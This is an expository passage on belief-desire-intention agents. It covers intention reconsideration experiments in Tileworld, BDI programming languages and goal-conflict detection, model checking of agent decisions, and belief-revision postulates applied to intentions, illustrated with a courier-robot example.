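The argument shows that a perfect override would replace deliberation with something that takes less computation. It doesn't rule out such an override, and one might exist in a simple enough world. Cariani, in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, accepts that an agent with plenty of computing power for its task doesn't need a separate filter. But he argues that agents lack that much power for many ordinary problems, such as choosing when to change the subject of a conversation or how to finish a half-written script. For these problems, nobody has a test that takes little computation and always gives the same answer as careful thought.

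The argument also assumes there is only one new option. A cook who hears a fire alarm knows she has to change her plan, but she may still have to think about what to do instead.

Since the override can't be perfect, a designer has to choose which mistakes to risk. If tubes are very expensive, Rosie should probably reconsider whenever there is an alternative to replacing one, even though she will sometimes waste time on an old tube that is about to fail. She should probably ignore spares if tubes differ very little, although she will sometimes miss a better one. Raising the threshold for reconsidering reduces wasted deliberation but increases missed opportunities. Bratman and colleagues suggest that an agent might adjust its own thresholds if it notices too many mistakes of one kind. It will probably notice wasted deliberation more easily than missed opportunities, because it never looked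 into the options it missed.

### Bold and cautious agents in Tileworld

*Introducing the Tileworld* (Pollack and Ringuette, 1990) presents a simulated world for testing strategies like these. Pollack and Ringuette expected the best strategy to depend largely on the environment. The agent moves around a grid, pushing tiles into holes and getting around obstacles, and a better target may appear while it is heading for another. Simari and Parsons later used a version without the tiles and obstacles to compare MDP and BDI agents.

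In their version of the override, a new hole triggers reconsideration if its score exceeds the current target's by more than a fixed number *v*. One of their methods of deliberation also takes distance into account. It estimates the value of a hole as

score ÷ (distance from agent to hole + twice the distance from the hole to each tile it needs)

Suppose the agent is heading for a hole worth 6 that is 4 steps away and needs two tiles, which are 1 and 2 steps from the hole. The hole's estimated value is 6 ÷ (4 + 2 + 4), or 0.6. A hole worth 8 appears 10 steps away, with its tiles 2 and 3 steps from it, so its value is 8 ÷ (10 + 4 + 6), or 0.4. If *v* is 1, the new hole triggers the override, and the agent deliberates, then keeps its original target. If *v* is 3, the agent avoids this wasted deliberation, but it would also ignore a hole worth 8 that was 2 steps away with both tiles right next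 to it, which has a value of 8 ÷ (2 + 2 + 2), or about 1.33.

Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, compared strategies for reconsidering plans in a simplified Tileworld. As Cariani describes the experiments, a cautious agent reconsidered at every tick of the clock, a bold agent only when it had finished with its current target, and an agent in between after a set number of ticks. "Bold" and "cautious" describe an agent's fixed policy, not its response on one occasion, and Cariani would prefer to call the bold agents "stubborn". The bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because they wasted no time reconsidering their current target, while the cautious agents did best when it changed very fast.

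Schut and Wooldridge ran a similar comparison that also varied the cost of planning. Their agent only has to walk to a hole to fill it. The main settings were:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Width of the grid | 20 |
| Score for each hole | 10 |
| Lifetime of a hole | 240 to 960 |
| Time between new holes | 60 to 240 |
| Rate of change of the world | 1 to 80 |
| Time steps needed to make a plan | 0, 1, 2 or 4 |
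| Length of a trial | 15,000 time steps |
| Number of trials | 25 |

Schut and Wooldridge measured an agent's effectiveness as its score divided by the highest score it could have achieved. The bold agent never replanned while executing a plan, and the cautious agent replanned before every action. When planning took no time, the bold agent was more effective up to a rate of change of about 28, and the cautious agent was more effective above that. In their earlier experiments, the bold agent had outperformed the cautious one when planning took no time, although by a negligible amount in very fast worlds, so the exact crossing point may not mean much. It is also unclear why boldness should help at all when replanning takes no time. They offer only the intuition that it is better to stick to a plan when the world is unlikely to change.

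Increasing the planning time hurt the cautious agent most because it plans before every step. If a trip takes 10 steps and making a plan takes 4 time steps, a bold agent plans once and arrives after 14 time steps. A cautious agent arrives after 50, and the hole may have disappeared by then.

Pollack repeated Kinny and Georgeff's work in a richer Tileworld, using a filter instead of a clock. Her agents had to keep themselves supplied with fuel, could stockpile tiles, and scored more for filling a hole with tiles of the right shape. She tested 14 degrees of commitment, ranging from an agent that seldom reconsidered before completing its plan to one that stopped to weigh up every change it noticed. She tested each degree at 11 rates of change, with 51 trials of 80,000 ticks per combination.

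More committed agents tended to do better, but beyond a certain point, further commitment made no difference. The advantage of the most committed agent over the least committed was not enormous, but it was statistically significant at every rate of change except the slowest and the fastest. As the world changed faster, this advantage grew and then shrank.

Pollack's explanation is that both the benefit of filtering and the harm of missing an opportunity grow as the world changes faster. In a slow world, the agent has few new options and plenty of time to consider them, so filtering helps little. Missing an opportunity does more harm in a faster world because the agent completes a smaller share of its tasks, so each one matters more to its score. At the fastest rate she tested, both agents failed at almost everything.

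Commitment never became a disadvantage in her experiments, whereas Kinny and Georgeff's cautious agents did better in very fast worlds. The time that reasoning takes may explain the difference, since Schut and Wooldridge's cautious agent did better in fast worlds when planning took no time but did badly when it took a long time. The kind of commitment may matter too, because an agent with an override can still respond to an important change, while one that reconsiders only at set times has to wait for its next review.

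### Treating deliberation as an action

A designer who chooses between boldness and caution in advance has to know how fast the world will change. Schut and Wooldridge wanted the agent to choose for itself as it goes along. They adapted a model by Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald in which an agent treats deliberation as one of its possible actions and estimates its value like any other. The agent always has a default action, which here is the next step of its current plan. The estimated value of deliberating is

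V(deliberate) = U(action that deliberation would lead to) − U(default action) − cost of the time

The agent deliberates if this value is positive and otherwise takes the default action. With Rosie's invented numbers, the formula gives 18 − 10 − 3 = 5 for the contrast and 12 − 10 − 3 = −1 for the repair. But she would know the 18 and the 12 only after deliberating, so a real agent has to estimate them from what it knows about its environment.

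In their Tileworld, the agent does this with a very simple rule. It deliberates if

average distance to a cell ÷ estimated number of new holes < distance to its target

Suppose the average distance is 10 steps, and the agent estimates that two holes have appeared since it last deliberated. The left-hand side is then 5. The agent deliberates if its target is 8 steps away and carries on if the target is 3 steps away. It knows how often holes appear, but not when or where they will.

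When planning took no time, this adaptive agent was more effective than both the bold and the cautious agent at every rate of change. As planning took longer, its lead over the bold agent shrank, and when making a plan took 4 steps the two were about equally effective. But the adaptive agent made far fewer moves, and Schut and Wooldridge conclude that it was still better. Whether that is right depends on how much of a resource each move uses. Making fewer moves would matter a lot to the courier, which uses charge whenever it drives.

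The adaptive agent reconsidered more often when the world changed faster. It also reconsidered more often when planning took longer, which is more surprising because one might expect it to avoid slow planning. Schut and Wooldridge explain that more can change while the agent is planning if planning takes longer, so the plan is more likely to need revising soon afterwards.

Cariani criticises the same rule, as it appears in a later paper by Schut and colleagues, for ignoring how much the new holes are worth and how close they are to the agent. The rule also makes the agent more likely to keep its plan when it is near the edge of the grid, where the average distance to other cells is greater. He also doubts that comparing two such rough quantities counts as reasoning about reasoning, because the agent is only running a simple test on its environment.

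Ignoring the value of holes does no harm in the experiments above, where every hole is worth 10, but the criticism is fair if we want a rule for other tasks. Schut and Wooldridge also gave the agent accurate information about how often holes appear and kept that rate fixed during a trial. A courier in a real city would have to learn how often chargers become free, and its estimate could become wrong as that rate changed during the day.

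### Reconsidering on cheap signals

Cariani's own proposal, published in *Philosophical Studies* in 2024, is a rule for the override that is meant to work for any task. Applying a generalised version of Pollack and Ringuette's rule would take almost as much work as deliberating. The agent would reconsider whenever a new option was sufficiently more desirable overall than its current intention, and working out how desirable an option is overall is most of what deliberation does.

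He therefore has the agent look separately at the things that make an option desirable, which he calls its determinants. In Tileworld, these include a hole's score and its distance from the agent. The override uses only determinants that the agent already knows or can estimate reliably at almost no cost. A new option triggers it if, for at least one such determinant *d*,

d(new option) − d(current intention) > τ_d

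Each determinant has its own threshold, τ_d. For distance, where less is better, *d* must be defined so that shorter distances give higher values. The agent compares the new option only with an intention about the same decision. For example, it would compare a new hole with the hole it is heading for, but not with its intention to refuel.

We can test this on a case where the signal that is quick to check misleads. Suppose the courier sees what a parcel is worth as soon as a dispatcher offers it, but needs two minutes of route planning to find out how much charge the delivery takes. It intends to deliver A, which is worth 10, and its threshold for worth is 5. When the dispatcher offers C, which is worth 16, the courier stops to reconsider. Two minutes later, it finds that delivering C up a steep hill would take 12 units of charge. It has only 10 units, so it keeps A and has wasted two minutes.

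The signal can also be absent when reconsidering would help. On another day, the courier has 10 units and no way to recharge. It intends to deliver A, which takes 6 units and leaves too little for B. The dispatcher then offers parcel D, which is worth 14 and is due at the same time as A. D is worth only 4 more than A, so the courier does not reconsider. But D takes just 3 units, so the courier could have delivered both D and B, for a total of 22 instead of 10.

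The false alarm over C did limited damage because the override only reopens deliberation, and the courier found out about the hill before changing its plan. The agent is worse off if deliberation can't correct the signal either. Cariani describes a Tileworld in which an agent always knows where the holes are, but learns what a hole is worth only when it is within 5 steps. Suppose the agent is 12 steps from a hole that it has already seen is worth 7, and a new hole opens 6 steps away. The shorter distance triggers the override. The agent guesses that the new hole is worth about 5, which seems good for such a short trip, so it changes course. One step later, it sees that the hole is worth only 1. The difference in score triggers the override again, and the agent turns back, having deliberated twice without getting closer to either hole.

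In the same world, the agent would ignore a distant hole worth 50, because it doesn't know the hole's score and the hole's distance doesn't make it attractive. Cariani accepts this kind of miss. He thinks only the most cautious agents should do complicated reasoning just to decide whether to reconsider.

Whether a cheap signal is good enough depends on how often it is right. A condition in the override pays for itself if

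(share of alarms that lead to a change) × (average gain from the change) > cost of deliberating

If one alarm in five leads to a change, and each change gains 5, the average gain per alarm is 1. If each deliberation loses 2, the courier should raise its threshold or find a better signal. For example, it might estimate the charge from the straight-line distance to the address. That estimate would make D look attractive but would still leave out C's hill.

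Cariani also considers an agent that has 99 points and only needs to reach 100. It is heading for a hole worth 3 points that is 10 steps away when a hole worth 1 point opens 5 steps away. The new hole has a lower score and may not be close enough to meet the distance threshold, so the agent may ignore it even though choosing it would let the agent finish sooner. His answer is to add "reaches 100 points" as another determinant. This works only if the designer thought of it beforehand. The designer of a STRIPS planner has much the same difficulty, because she has to work out in advance which effects of an action will matter.

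### Habits of reconsideration

Cariani takes some of his motivation from Bratman, who thinks that people rarely deliberate about whether to reconsider their plans and instead rely on habits, such as noticing some kinds of news and ignoring others. In his 1992 paper on the stability of intention, Bratman asked when it is reasonable for someone to act on such a habit.

Someone who comes to believe that she can't do what she intends has to reconsider, and someone who merely finds another reason for her plan normally has no need to. Other cases fall between these. Suppose she has decided to go to the theatre instead of a piano concert, and finds that the theatre tickets cost more than she expected, or learns on the way that a string quartet is also playing. Her habits matter here because she could reconsider but doesn't have to.

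Donald Davidson compared an intention to an interim report, which suggests that an agent should give it no weight once her view of the situation changes. Bratman thinks this overlooks the disruption of reopening the question, since someone who intends to go to the theatre may have arranged the rest of her evening around it. On his account, not reconsidering is reasonable if it comes from a reasonable habit, and a habit is reasonable if it does enough, in the long run, to help the agent satisfy her rational desires. So if Rosie has a reasonable habit of ignoring spare tubes, she is not unreasonable to ignore one on a day when the spare was better and she could easily have found out. Her boldness leads to a worse result that day, but one such result doesn't make the habit unreasonable.

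Bratman also counts a benefit that the Tileworld agents could not have because they worked alone. People are more willing to make a lunch date with someone who seldom changes her plans, and someone who knows that she sticks to her projects can more easily justify the early sacrifices of writing a book. Similarly, customers will be more willing to wait at home for the courier if it rarely abandons a parcel for a better one. A designer could therefore give promised parcels a higher threshold, perhaps above the level that would be best if saving deliberation were the only benefit.

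Judging habits by their results leads to a problem that the philosopher J. J. C. Smart raised for rules in ethics. Suppose the theatregoer has a good habit of ignoring other concerts, and a friend offers her a free ticket to hear her favourite pianist. She can see that changing her plan is well worth it. If she values the habit only for its results, it would be strange to follow it when she knows the results will be worse. Bratman therefore holds that a person has to reconsider, whatever her habits, when it is obvious to her that reconsidering is worth it and she has no special reason to distrust her judgement.

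Edward McClennen rejected this exception, using a version of the toxin puzzle in which the billionaire pays only if a machine confirms that you are capable of carrying out your intention. McClennen's "resolute chooser" sticks to such plans as a policy, so she drinks the toxin and gets the million. Bratman replies that by the afternoon she obviously has nothing to gain by drinking, so she should reconsider.

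But he suggests that the designer of a robot may be able to leave out the exception. She chooses the rules once, by their long-run results, and does not have to follow them herself. Suppose customers pay the courier 3 extra for a guaranteed delivery, and it makes 100 such deliveries. If keeping the guarantee means turning down ten offers that would each have earned 6 more, the courier gains 300 and gives up 60. It gets the 300 only if customers trust it to keep its promise even when a better offer is obvious, so it would earn less under a rule with Bratman's exception.

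This works most easily for a courier that simply follows the rule. A courier that estimated the value of reconsidering, as Schut and Wooldridge's agent does, could work out that breaking its promise would be better this time. It would then be in much the same position as the person Bratman worried about, and its designer would have to exclude promised parcels from the estimate.

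## How agent programming languages check goals against beliefs

The courier's designer still has to write her rules as a program. Several programming languages for BDI agents have beliefs, goals and plan recipes built in. Many of them follow the Procedural Reasoning System (PRS), which Michael Georgeff and others developed in the 1980s. Georgeff and colleagues mention a BDI program that diagnosed faults on the space shuttle. In 1996 Anand Rao published AgentSpeak, a small formal language meant to capture how such systems work. Jason is a later implementation of it.

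### One cycle at a time

Agents in these languages choose from a library of plan recipes that a programmer wrote in advance. Sardina and Padgham (2007), in *Goals in the Context of BDI Plan Failure and Planning*, write a recipe as

e : ψ ← P

Here e is the event that the recipe responds to. The context condition ψ is something the agent has to believe before it can use the recipe. The body P can contain actions, tests, changes to the agent's beliefs, and subgoals, which are further events that need recipes of their own. The interpreter, which is the program that runs the agent, repeats this cycle:

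1. An event arrives, either from outside or as a subgoal of a recipe in progress.
2. The interpreter finds the recipes that match the event.
3. It tests their context conditions against the agent's beliefs.
4. It adopts one of the recipes that pass, as a new intention or as part of an existing one.
5. It picks one of the agent's intentions and executes a single step of it.

The interpreter doesn't search for sequences of actions, so it can respond quickly. It also chooses each recipe as late as possible, when the agent's beliefs are most up to date. If a recipe fails, most working systems try another one for the same event, and the goal fails only when no recipe is left.

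Suppose the courier has 10 units of charge and one recipe for deliveries:

deliver(X) : charge ≥ need(X) ← load X; drive to X's address; hand X over

As before, parcel A needs 6 units and parcel B needs 5. Two requests arrive one after the other:

| Cycle | New event | Test | Step executed | Charge afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deliver A | 10 ≥ 6, passes | Load A | 10 |
| 2 | Deliver B | 10 ≥ 5, passes | Load B | 10 |
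| 3 | – | – | Drive to A's address | 4 |
| 4 | – | – | Hand A over | 4 |
| 5 | – | – | Drive towards B's address | 0, one unit short |

Either intention would have been fine alone. The interpreter tested each one against the courier's beliefs but never compared the two with each other, which the compatibility filter in Bratman's design would have done. The result also depends on when the request for B arrives. If it had arrived after cycle 3, the test would have been 4 ≥ 5, and the courier would have turned B down.

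The designer can fix this by having the courier record the charge it has promised. The context condition becomes "charge − reserved ≥ need(X)", and the first step of the recipe adds need(X) to "reserved". After the courier accepts A, the test for B is 10 − 6 ≥ 5, which fails.

But suppose the courier also intends to send a status report, and the interpreter chooses that intention for the next step after accepting A. The courier has not yet reserved any charge for A when B arrives, so it again accepts both parcels. Pokahr, Braubach and Lamersdorf complain that BDI systems assume an agent's goals are consistent, which leaves developers to handle conflicts in an "error-prone ad-hoc manner". They propose letting developers declare how goals relate to one another so that the system can decide which to pursue.

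PRS also leaves the designer to decide how an application's beliefs, desires and intentions affect its reasoning, as Pollack points out in the paper by Georgeff and colleagues.

### Events to respond to and states to reach

In the recipe above, "deliver B" is just the name of an event. When the interpreter reaches the end of the recipe, it treats the goal as finished, whether or not the customer has the parcel. *Declarative & Procedural Goals in Intelligent Agent Systems* (Winikoff, Padgham and colleagues, 2002) calls this the procedural view of a goal. On the declarative view, a goal is a state of the world that the agent wants to reach.

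They illustrate the difference with a hungry cat that plans to jump onto a chair and from there to a table with food on it. After the first jump, someone moves the chair too far from the table. The plan has failed but the cat is still hungry, so it finds another route along a shelf. It comes across food on the shelf, eats there and forgets about the table. If instead someone takes the food from the table, the cat completes its plan but still has to look for food. A cat that only responded to events might walk past the food on the shelf, or stop at the empty table as if it had succeeded.

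Winikoff and colleagues therefore propose a construct written Goal(s, P, f), which means "achieve s using the recipes P, and fail if f becomes true". The interpreter keeps checking s and f against the agent's beliefs:

- If the agent believes s, the goal succeeds, and the agent abandons whatever is left of P.
- If the agent believes f, the goal fails, and the agent also abandons P.
- If P comes to an end and the agent believes neither, the agent tries P again.

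For the courier, s could be "B is delivered" and f could be "B's deadline has passed". If the courier learns on the way that another robot has delivered B, it can turn round at once. With the event-based recipe, it would drive on and try to hand over a parcel the customer no longer needs.

The designer can use the condition f to choose a commitment strategy. If f is never true, the courier is blindly committed to the goal. If f is true when success is impossible, the courier is single-minded. If f is also true when the order is cancelled, the courier is open-minded.

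### What GOAL allows

GOAL, a language that Koen Hindriks and colleagues published in 2001, also treats goals as states. Winikoff and colleagues report that in GOAL, an agent's beliefs must not already imply any of its goals, and each goal must be satisfiable, meaning that it could be true in some situation. Under the first condition, the courier loses the goal "B is delivered" as soon as it believes that B is delivered. The second condition rules out only contradictions, so a courier with 10 units and no charger could still have the goal "A and B are both delivered", even though its beliefs about its battery make that impossible.

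GOAL does not require an agent's goals to be consistent with one another. An agent can have both p and ¬p as goals, achieve one, drop it, and then achieve the other. So agglomeration fails for goals, meaning that having the goals a and b does not give the agent the goal "a and b". This departs less from Rao and Georgeff's consistency requirement than it seems to. The courier can sensibly want to be at A's address and at B's address because it means to be there at different times, and the goals would be consistent if they included those times. But visiting the addresses at different times doesn't help when the courier has only 10 units, since it runs out whichever address it visits first.

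### Giving up on a means without giving up the end

An agent can also give up on a goal too soon or too late. Sardina and Padgham describe an agent who wants to quench her thirst and goes to a shop for a can of soda. The shop has sold out of soda but has bottled water. In AgentSpeak, she may drop her whole intention to quench her thirst, because the language allows an agent to drop an intention as soon as it cannot take the next step. In CAN, the language that Winikoff and colleagues had built around their goal construct, she may stand in the shop waiting for a delivery of soda, because she still has the goal of buying soda and its failure condition has not become true.

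Sardina and Padgham's language, CANPLAN2, lets an agent give up on buying soda and buy water instead. When the agent can't pursue a subgoal further, the interpreter looks for another way to achieve that subgoal, and then for another way to achieve the goal it serves. If the interpreter finds no alternative at any level, the agent keeps its goal and waits. Waiting seems right when a courier is stuck behind a lorry, since dropping the delivery would not get it there sooner.

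They also make the interpreter review the agent's goals at the end of every cycle. The interpreter executes a step, takes in any new events and sensor readings, and then removes every goal whose s or f the agent now believes. They prove that if an agent starts with no goals it believes achieved or failed, it will have none after any later cycle, because the review continues until there is nothing left to remove. They could not define a similar guarantee for goals that are only events, because an event doesn't include a record of its purpose.

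The proof guarantees only that the courier drops a goal when it believes one of the failure conditions the programmer listed for that goal. Unless the programmer listed every way of failing, this is weaker than dropping every goal it believes impossible. Suppose f for the courier's goal of delivering both parcels is "a customer has cancelled", and the charger breaks down for good. The courier may believe that it can no longer make both deliveries, but it keeps the goal because f is still false.

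The retry rule has a similar weakness, which Sardina and Padgham acknowledge. They assume that if a recipe's context condition is true, there is good reason to expect the recipe to work. Suppose the courier's recipe for handing over a parcel is to ring the bell, and its context condition is that the courier is at the door. If the bell is broken, the courier will ring it, find that the parcel is still undelivered, and ring again. The courier never looks for another recipe because the context condition stays true.

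CANPLAN2 handles only goals to reach a state. An agent may also have a maintenance goal, which is to keep some state true, such as having enough battery charge for a return journey (Harland, Thangarajah and Yorke-Smith, 2022, *Quantifying the progress of goals in intelligent agents*). Such a goal could stop the courier from stranding itself, but the courier might notice the problem only after promising both deliveries.

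### Finding conflicts before starting

CANPLAN2 adopts a new goal without comparing it with the agent's other goals, and Sardina and Padgham list this among its limitations. In *A Formal Framework for Reasoning about Goal Interactions*, Winikoff reports that the Jason, JACK and 2APL platforms do not try to detect interactions between goals either.

Thangarajah, Padgham and Winikoff (2003), in *Detecting & Avoiding Interference Between Goals in Intelligent Agents*, were among the first to work on adding such a check. Their approach relies on the fact that a programmer has already written the recipes, so a program can work out what a goal may involve before the agent starts on it. Goals and recipes form a tree. To achieve a goal, an agent needs only one of its recipes, but to complete a recipe, it has to achieve all of its subgoals. A program can therefore summarise the charge that each goal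 needs by working up from the bottom:

- For a recipe, add up what its steps and subgoals need.
- For a goal, take the lowest need among its recipes as the best case and the highest as the worst case.

Suppose the courier can deliver A by the river road for 6 units or by the hill road for 7. It can deliver B for 5, or sometimes hand B to another robot at the depot for 0.

| Situation | A | B | Both | Charge | Result |
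|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No other robot | 6 to 7 | 5 | 11 to 12 | 10 | Definite conflict |
| Another robot at the depot | 6 to 7 | 0 to 5 | 6 to 12 | 10 | Possible conflict |
| No other robot, battery full | 6 to 7 | 5 | 11 to 12 | 15 | No conflict |

The courier has to give up one of its goals when there is a definite conflict, at least until someone gives it a new recipe. With a possible conflict, it can keep both if it chooses its recipes carefully. In the second row, it has to hand B over because it cannot make both deliveries itself, even by the river road.

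The program has to add up the needs across the whole tree because goals, like intentions, can be compatible in pairs but not as a set. In an example from Winikoff and colleagues, an agent has 50 units of energy and a goal with two subgoals that need 25 each. A new goal that needs 20 fits with either subgoal but not with both. Adding up needs works for resources that the agent uses up, but two goals can take turns with a communication channel, which is free again once a recipe has finished with it.

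A similar summary covers effects. It lists the subgoals that come up whichever recipes the agent picks, and those that come up only for some choices. Two goals definitely conflict if their unavoidable subgoals clash, and are safe to pursue together if none of their possible subgoals clash. Otherwise, the conflict depends on which recipes the agent picks. For example, a cat that wants to eat and to scratch the table can do both at once if it eats from the table, but not if it eats from the shelf. The agent can also use the summaries to find steps that serve both goals. Driving to the beach and driving to the garage may both require petrol, so the driver can fill up once for both.

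Some conflicts arise only from the order of the steps. *Robust execution of belief-desire-intention-based agent programs* (Yao, 2017) describes how agents that pursue several goals in parallel interleave the steps of different plans, which can cause conflicts between the plans. Suppose the courier opens its cargo door to hand over A, but the interpreter switches to the intention to deliver B before the handover. If the next step of that intention is to close the door and drive off, A stays on board. The courier can avoid this by holding back the second intention until it no longer needs the door open for the first.

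### What the checking costs

In *Theoretical and Experimental Results on the Goal-Plan Tree Problem*, Shaw, Farwer and Bordini (2008) measured what an agent gains from checks like these. They used Petri nets, diagrams that model processes by moving tokens between places, and needed fewer summaries than Thangarajah and colleagues did. In one experiment, they gave an agent 30 goals that used five kinds of resource and compared it with a "dummy" agent that did not reason in this way. They ran each set-up 50 times.

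The dummy agent started all 30 goals. Unless resources were plentiful, it ran out of resources after completing only a few. The reasoning agent started only the goals it had enough resources to complete, and it completed them all. When resources were low or medium, it achieved 36% to 96% more goals than the dummy agent in about the same time. When resources were plentiful, both agents could achieve every goal, and the reasoning agent was slightly faster because it tended to choose recipes with fewer steps.

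In a second experiment, 20 goals could also interfere with or help one another. The dummy agent now failed at some of them even with plenty of resources, because pursuing one goal undid what another needed. The reasoning agent achieved all 20 with only a medium supply of resources, since a single step sometimes served several goals.

These results show that checking is much better than not checking when resources are scarce, but not which method of checking is best, because the dummy agent was the only competitor. The running times also leave out the work of building the Petri nets, which Shaw and colleagues did by hand.

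Nor can any known method be fast on every tree. Shaw and colleagues proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether an agent can schedule its recipes so as to achieve all its goals without running out of resources. In other words, the problem is as hard as a large family of puzzles for which nobody knows a method that stays fast as the puzzles grow. One such puzzle asks whether we can make each of a, b and c true or false so that both of these come out true:

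(a or b or c) and (not-a or not-b or c)

To turn this into a problem about goals, we make each bracket a subgoal and each of its three terms a recipe for achieving it. Each letter has one unit of a resource, and the recipes for a and for not-a both use up the same unit, so the agent can't use both. If a recipe appears in both brackets, as c does, carrying it out once achieves both subgoals. The agent can achieve both subgoals exactly when the puzzle has a solution, so a fast method for all goal trees would also solve all such puzzles quickly.

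The courier's best-case and worst-case totals are easy to compute because they leave out this search. They are enough to identify a definite conflict, but when a conflict is only possible, the courier still has to search for recipes that fit together.

### Looking ahead with a planner

An interpreter that chooses each recipe as late as possible can make a bad choice that becomes apparent only when it is too late to undo. This is a serious risk for the courier, which cannot return to the depot once it has left. CANPLAN2 lets the programmer mark part of a recipe as a planning goal, written Plan(P). The agent then simulates P, using the same recipes and STRIPS-style descriptions of its actions, and takes the first step only if it has found a way to finish P.

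Suppose the designer puts both deliveries inside one planning goal. The planner simulates them in either order and finds that 10 units of charge are too few. If the goal also allows recharging, and the courier believes the charger is free, the planner finds that recharging first works. Otherwise the goal fails while the courier is still at the depot, and the courier can try something else.

The planner would not help if the designer gave each delivery its own planning goal. The courier would simulate A and B separately, each with 10 units, and both simulations would succeed. The planner follows only one intention at a time, so the courier would run out of charge as before. The designer has to either know which goals might conflict and put them under one planning goal, or combine planning with the summaries described above.

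The simulation also assumes that nothing else changes. CANPLAN2 looks ahead again before each later step, so if another robot takes the charger, it can detect that the rest of the plan no longer works. The planning goal then fails, because CANPLAN2 does not repair the plan, and the agent has to try another recipe for some higher goal, if it has one.

This kind of planner only combines recipes from the library. According to the thesis *Extending agent languages for multiagent domains*, a designer has to redesign such an agent when it needs a plan that nobody foresaw. The thesis adds a way for the agent to generate new plans itself. For example, a courier that searches backward from its goal could discover that it should recharge before leaving. But the search takes time, and speed was the main reason for using stored recipes.

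### Proving what an agent will choose

A designer may want proof that her program never sends the courier out without enough charge. In *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2018) use model checking, in which a program searches every possible run of a system for one that breaks a given rule. They apply it only to the part of a robot or vehicle that makes the decisions, and leave the engines and steering to separate analysis.

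This changes what they prove. Let □ mean "at every future moment" and let B mean "the agent believes that". The usual safety claim is

□ ¬bad,

that nothing bad ever happens. To prove this about a robot, one would need a model of everything around it. Dennis and colleagues prove instead that

□ B ¬bad,

that the agent always believes nothing bad is happening. They describe the aim as showing that the agent never *deliberately* makes a choice it believes to be unsafe. The formula is slightly stronger than that description, since a courier with no belief at all about its charge would not be choosing against its beliefs, but would still violate the formula.

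They avoid modelling the world by working out what information the agent could receive and trying every combination of it. If the courier had three yes-or-no sensors, it could receive 8 combinations in each cycle and 4,096 different sequences over four cycles. The number of sequences grows quickly, but the agent's choices are finite, whereas their effects in the world usually are not. The checker can also run the agent's actual program instead of a model of it. This is typically much slower but avoids mistakes in translating the program into a model. Dennis and colleagues apply the method to search and rescue, satellites and adaptive cruise control.

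The courier's designer could use the checker to verify that whenever the courier drives off, it believes it has enough charge for every parcel on board. For her first program, the checker would find the run in which both requests arrive before the courier leaves. It would also find the fault in her repaired version, where the interpreter sends a status report before reserving any charge. She could easily miss this fault in ordinary testing because it depends on two events happening in a particular order.

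A successful proof still covers only the courier's decisions. Suppose the courier leaves with both parcels because its gauge reads 11. If the gauge reads one unit too high, the courier has only 10 and will be stranded, although it never chose against its beliefs. To prove anything about the world, the designer has to add assumptions such as "the gauge is never more than one unit too high" and "the two trips never take more than 11 units". She can then make the courier wait for a reading of at least 12. Dennis and colleagues want such assumptions stated where users of the system can see them, because in a model of the whole world they would be hard to find among the other details. Someone still has to test the gauge, and the checker will not look for anything the designer left out of her definition of "bad".

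Claims about success have the same limit. Dennis and colleagues prove that the agent will eventually believe it has achieved something good, not that it will achieve it. A courier that leaves B on the wrong doorstep can satisfy the proven property if it believes it delivered B correctly.

The table below compares the languages with the consistency requirements from earlier sections. "Left to the programmer" means that the programmer can write the check herself, for example in a context condition.

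| Requirement | PRS, AgentSpeak and Jason | GOAL | CANPLAN2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping goals believed achieved | Left to the programmer | Enforced | Enforced for state goals |
| Not intending what one believes impossible | Left to the programmer | Enforced only for contradictions | Enforced for the failure conditions she lists |
| No contradictory goals | Left to the programmer | Ignored, since the agent may achieve them at different times | Left to the programmer |
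| Intentions that can all succeed if beliefs are true | Left to the programmer | Left to the programmer | Left to the programmer, who can put several goals in one planning goal |
| Means-end coherence | Partly enforced, since an adopted recipe includes its steps | Left to the programmer | Partly enforced; the agent also needs a matching recipe before it adopts a state goal |
| Intending what one believes one ought to do | Ignored | Ignored | Ignored |

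## Revising intentions when beliefs change

Suppose the courier is at the depot with 10 units of charge and intends to recharge, deliver parcel A and deliver parcel B. It then learns that the charger will be broken all day. It can no longer carry out all three intentions, and a wide-scope rule requires only that it stop having this combination of beliefs and intentions.

Parcel A is still worth 10 and parcel B is worth 8. Suppose also that it costs the courier 3 in tolls and wear to deliver A, 2 to deliver B, and 1 to recharge.

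| Intentions | Still possible? | Value minus cost |
|---|---|---|
| Recharge, deliver A, deliver B | No, the charger is broken | 18 − 6 = 12 |
| Deliver A and B without recharging | No, this takes 11 units | – |
| Deliver A | Yes | 10 − 3 = 7 |
| Deliver B | Yes | 8 − 2 = 6 |
| None | Yes | 0 |

The last three sets are consistent with what the courier now believes. Even giving up every intention would remove the conflict, but the courier would then deliver nothing.

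### The smallest change

Logicians had already studied a similar problem about beliefs. In 1985, Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published the best-known theory of belief revision, called AGM after their initials. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *AGM Postulates* lists eight conditions on how an agent should revise its beliefs. The agent has to accept the new belief. If the new belief doesn't conflict with its old ones, it keeps them all. If it does, the agent has to restore consistency, and the guiding idea is that it should give up no more than necessary. Suppose the courier believes that the charger works and that a working charger has its light on, and then sees that the light is off. It has to give up one of those two beliefs but not both, and the postulates don't determine which.

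If we apply the same idea to intentions, the courier should not give up everything, because it can keep one delivery. But keeping only A is as small a change as keeping only B. The courier could look for more evidence to decide between its two beliefs about the charger, but that evidence won't help it choose between the parcels. To do that, it needs to know what each parcel is worth.

### Benefit first, then closeness

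Grant, Kraus and colleagues (2010), in *Postulates for revising BDI structures*, add values and costs to a model of beliefs, desires and intentions. An intention in their model is a recipe that the agent has selected, which pairs an action with its result. The agent is rational if it satisfies five axioms:

1. Its beliefs are consistent.
2. For each intention, it believes that it can perform the action and that doing so will bring about the result.
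3. Its intended results are consistent with one another.
4. It does not already believe that any of these results is true.
5. No other set of intentions that satisfies the first four axioms has a higher benefit.

The benefit is the value of the desires that the agent would satisfy by carrying out its intentions, minus the cost of the actions. An agent that satisfies only the first four axioms is "weakly rational". The courier is weakly rational if it intends to deliver just A, just B or neither. By the fifth axiom, it should deliver just A, which has a benefit of 7. If a new toll adds 2 to the cost of delivering A, it should deliver just B instead.

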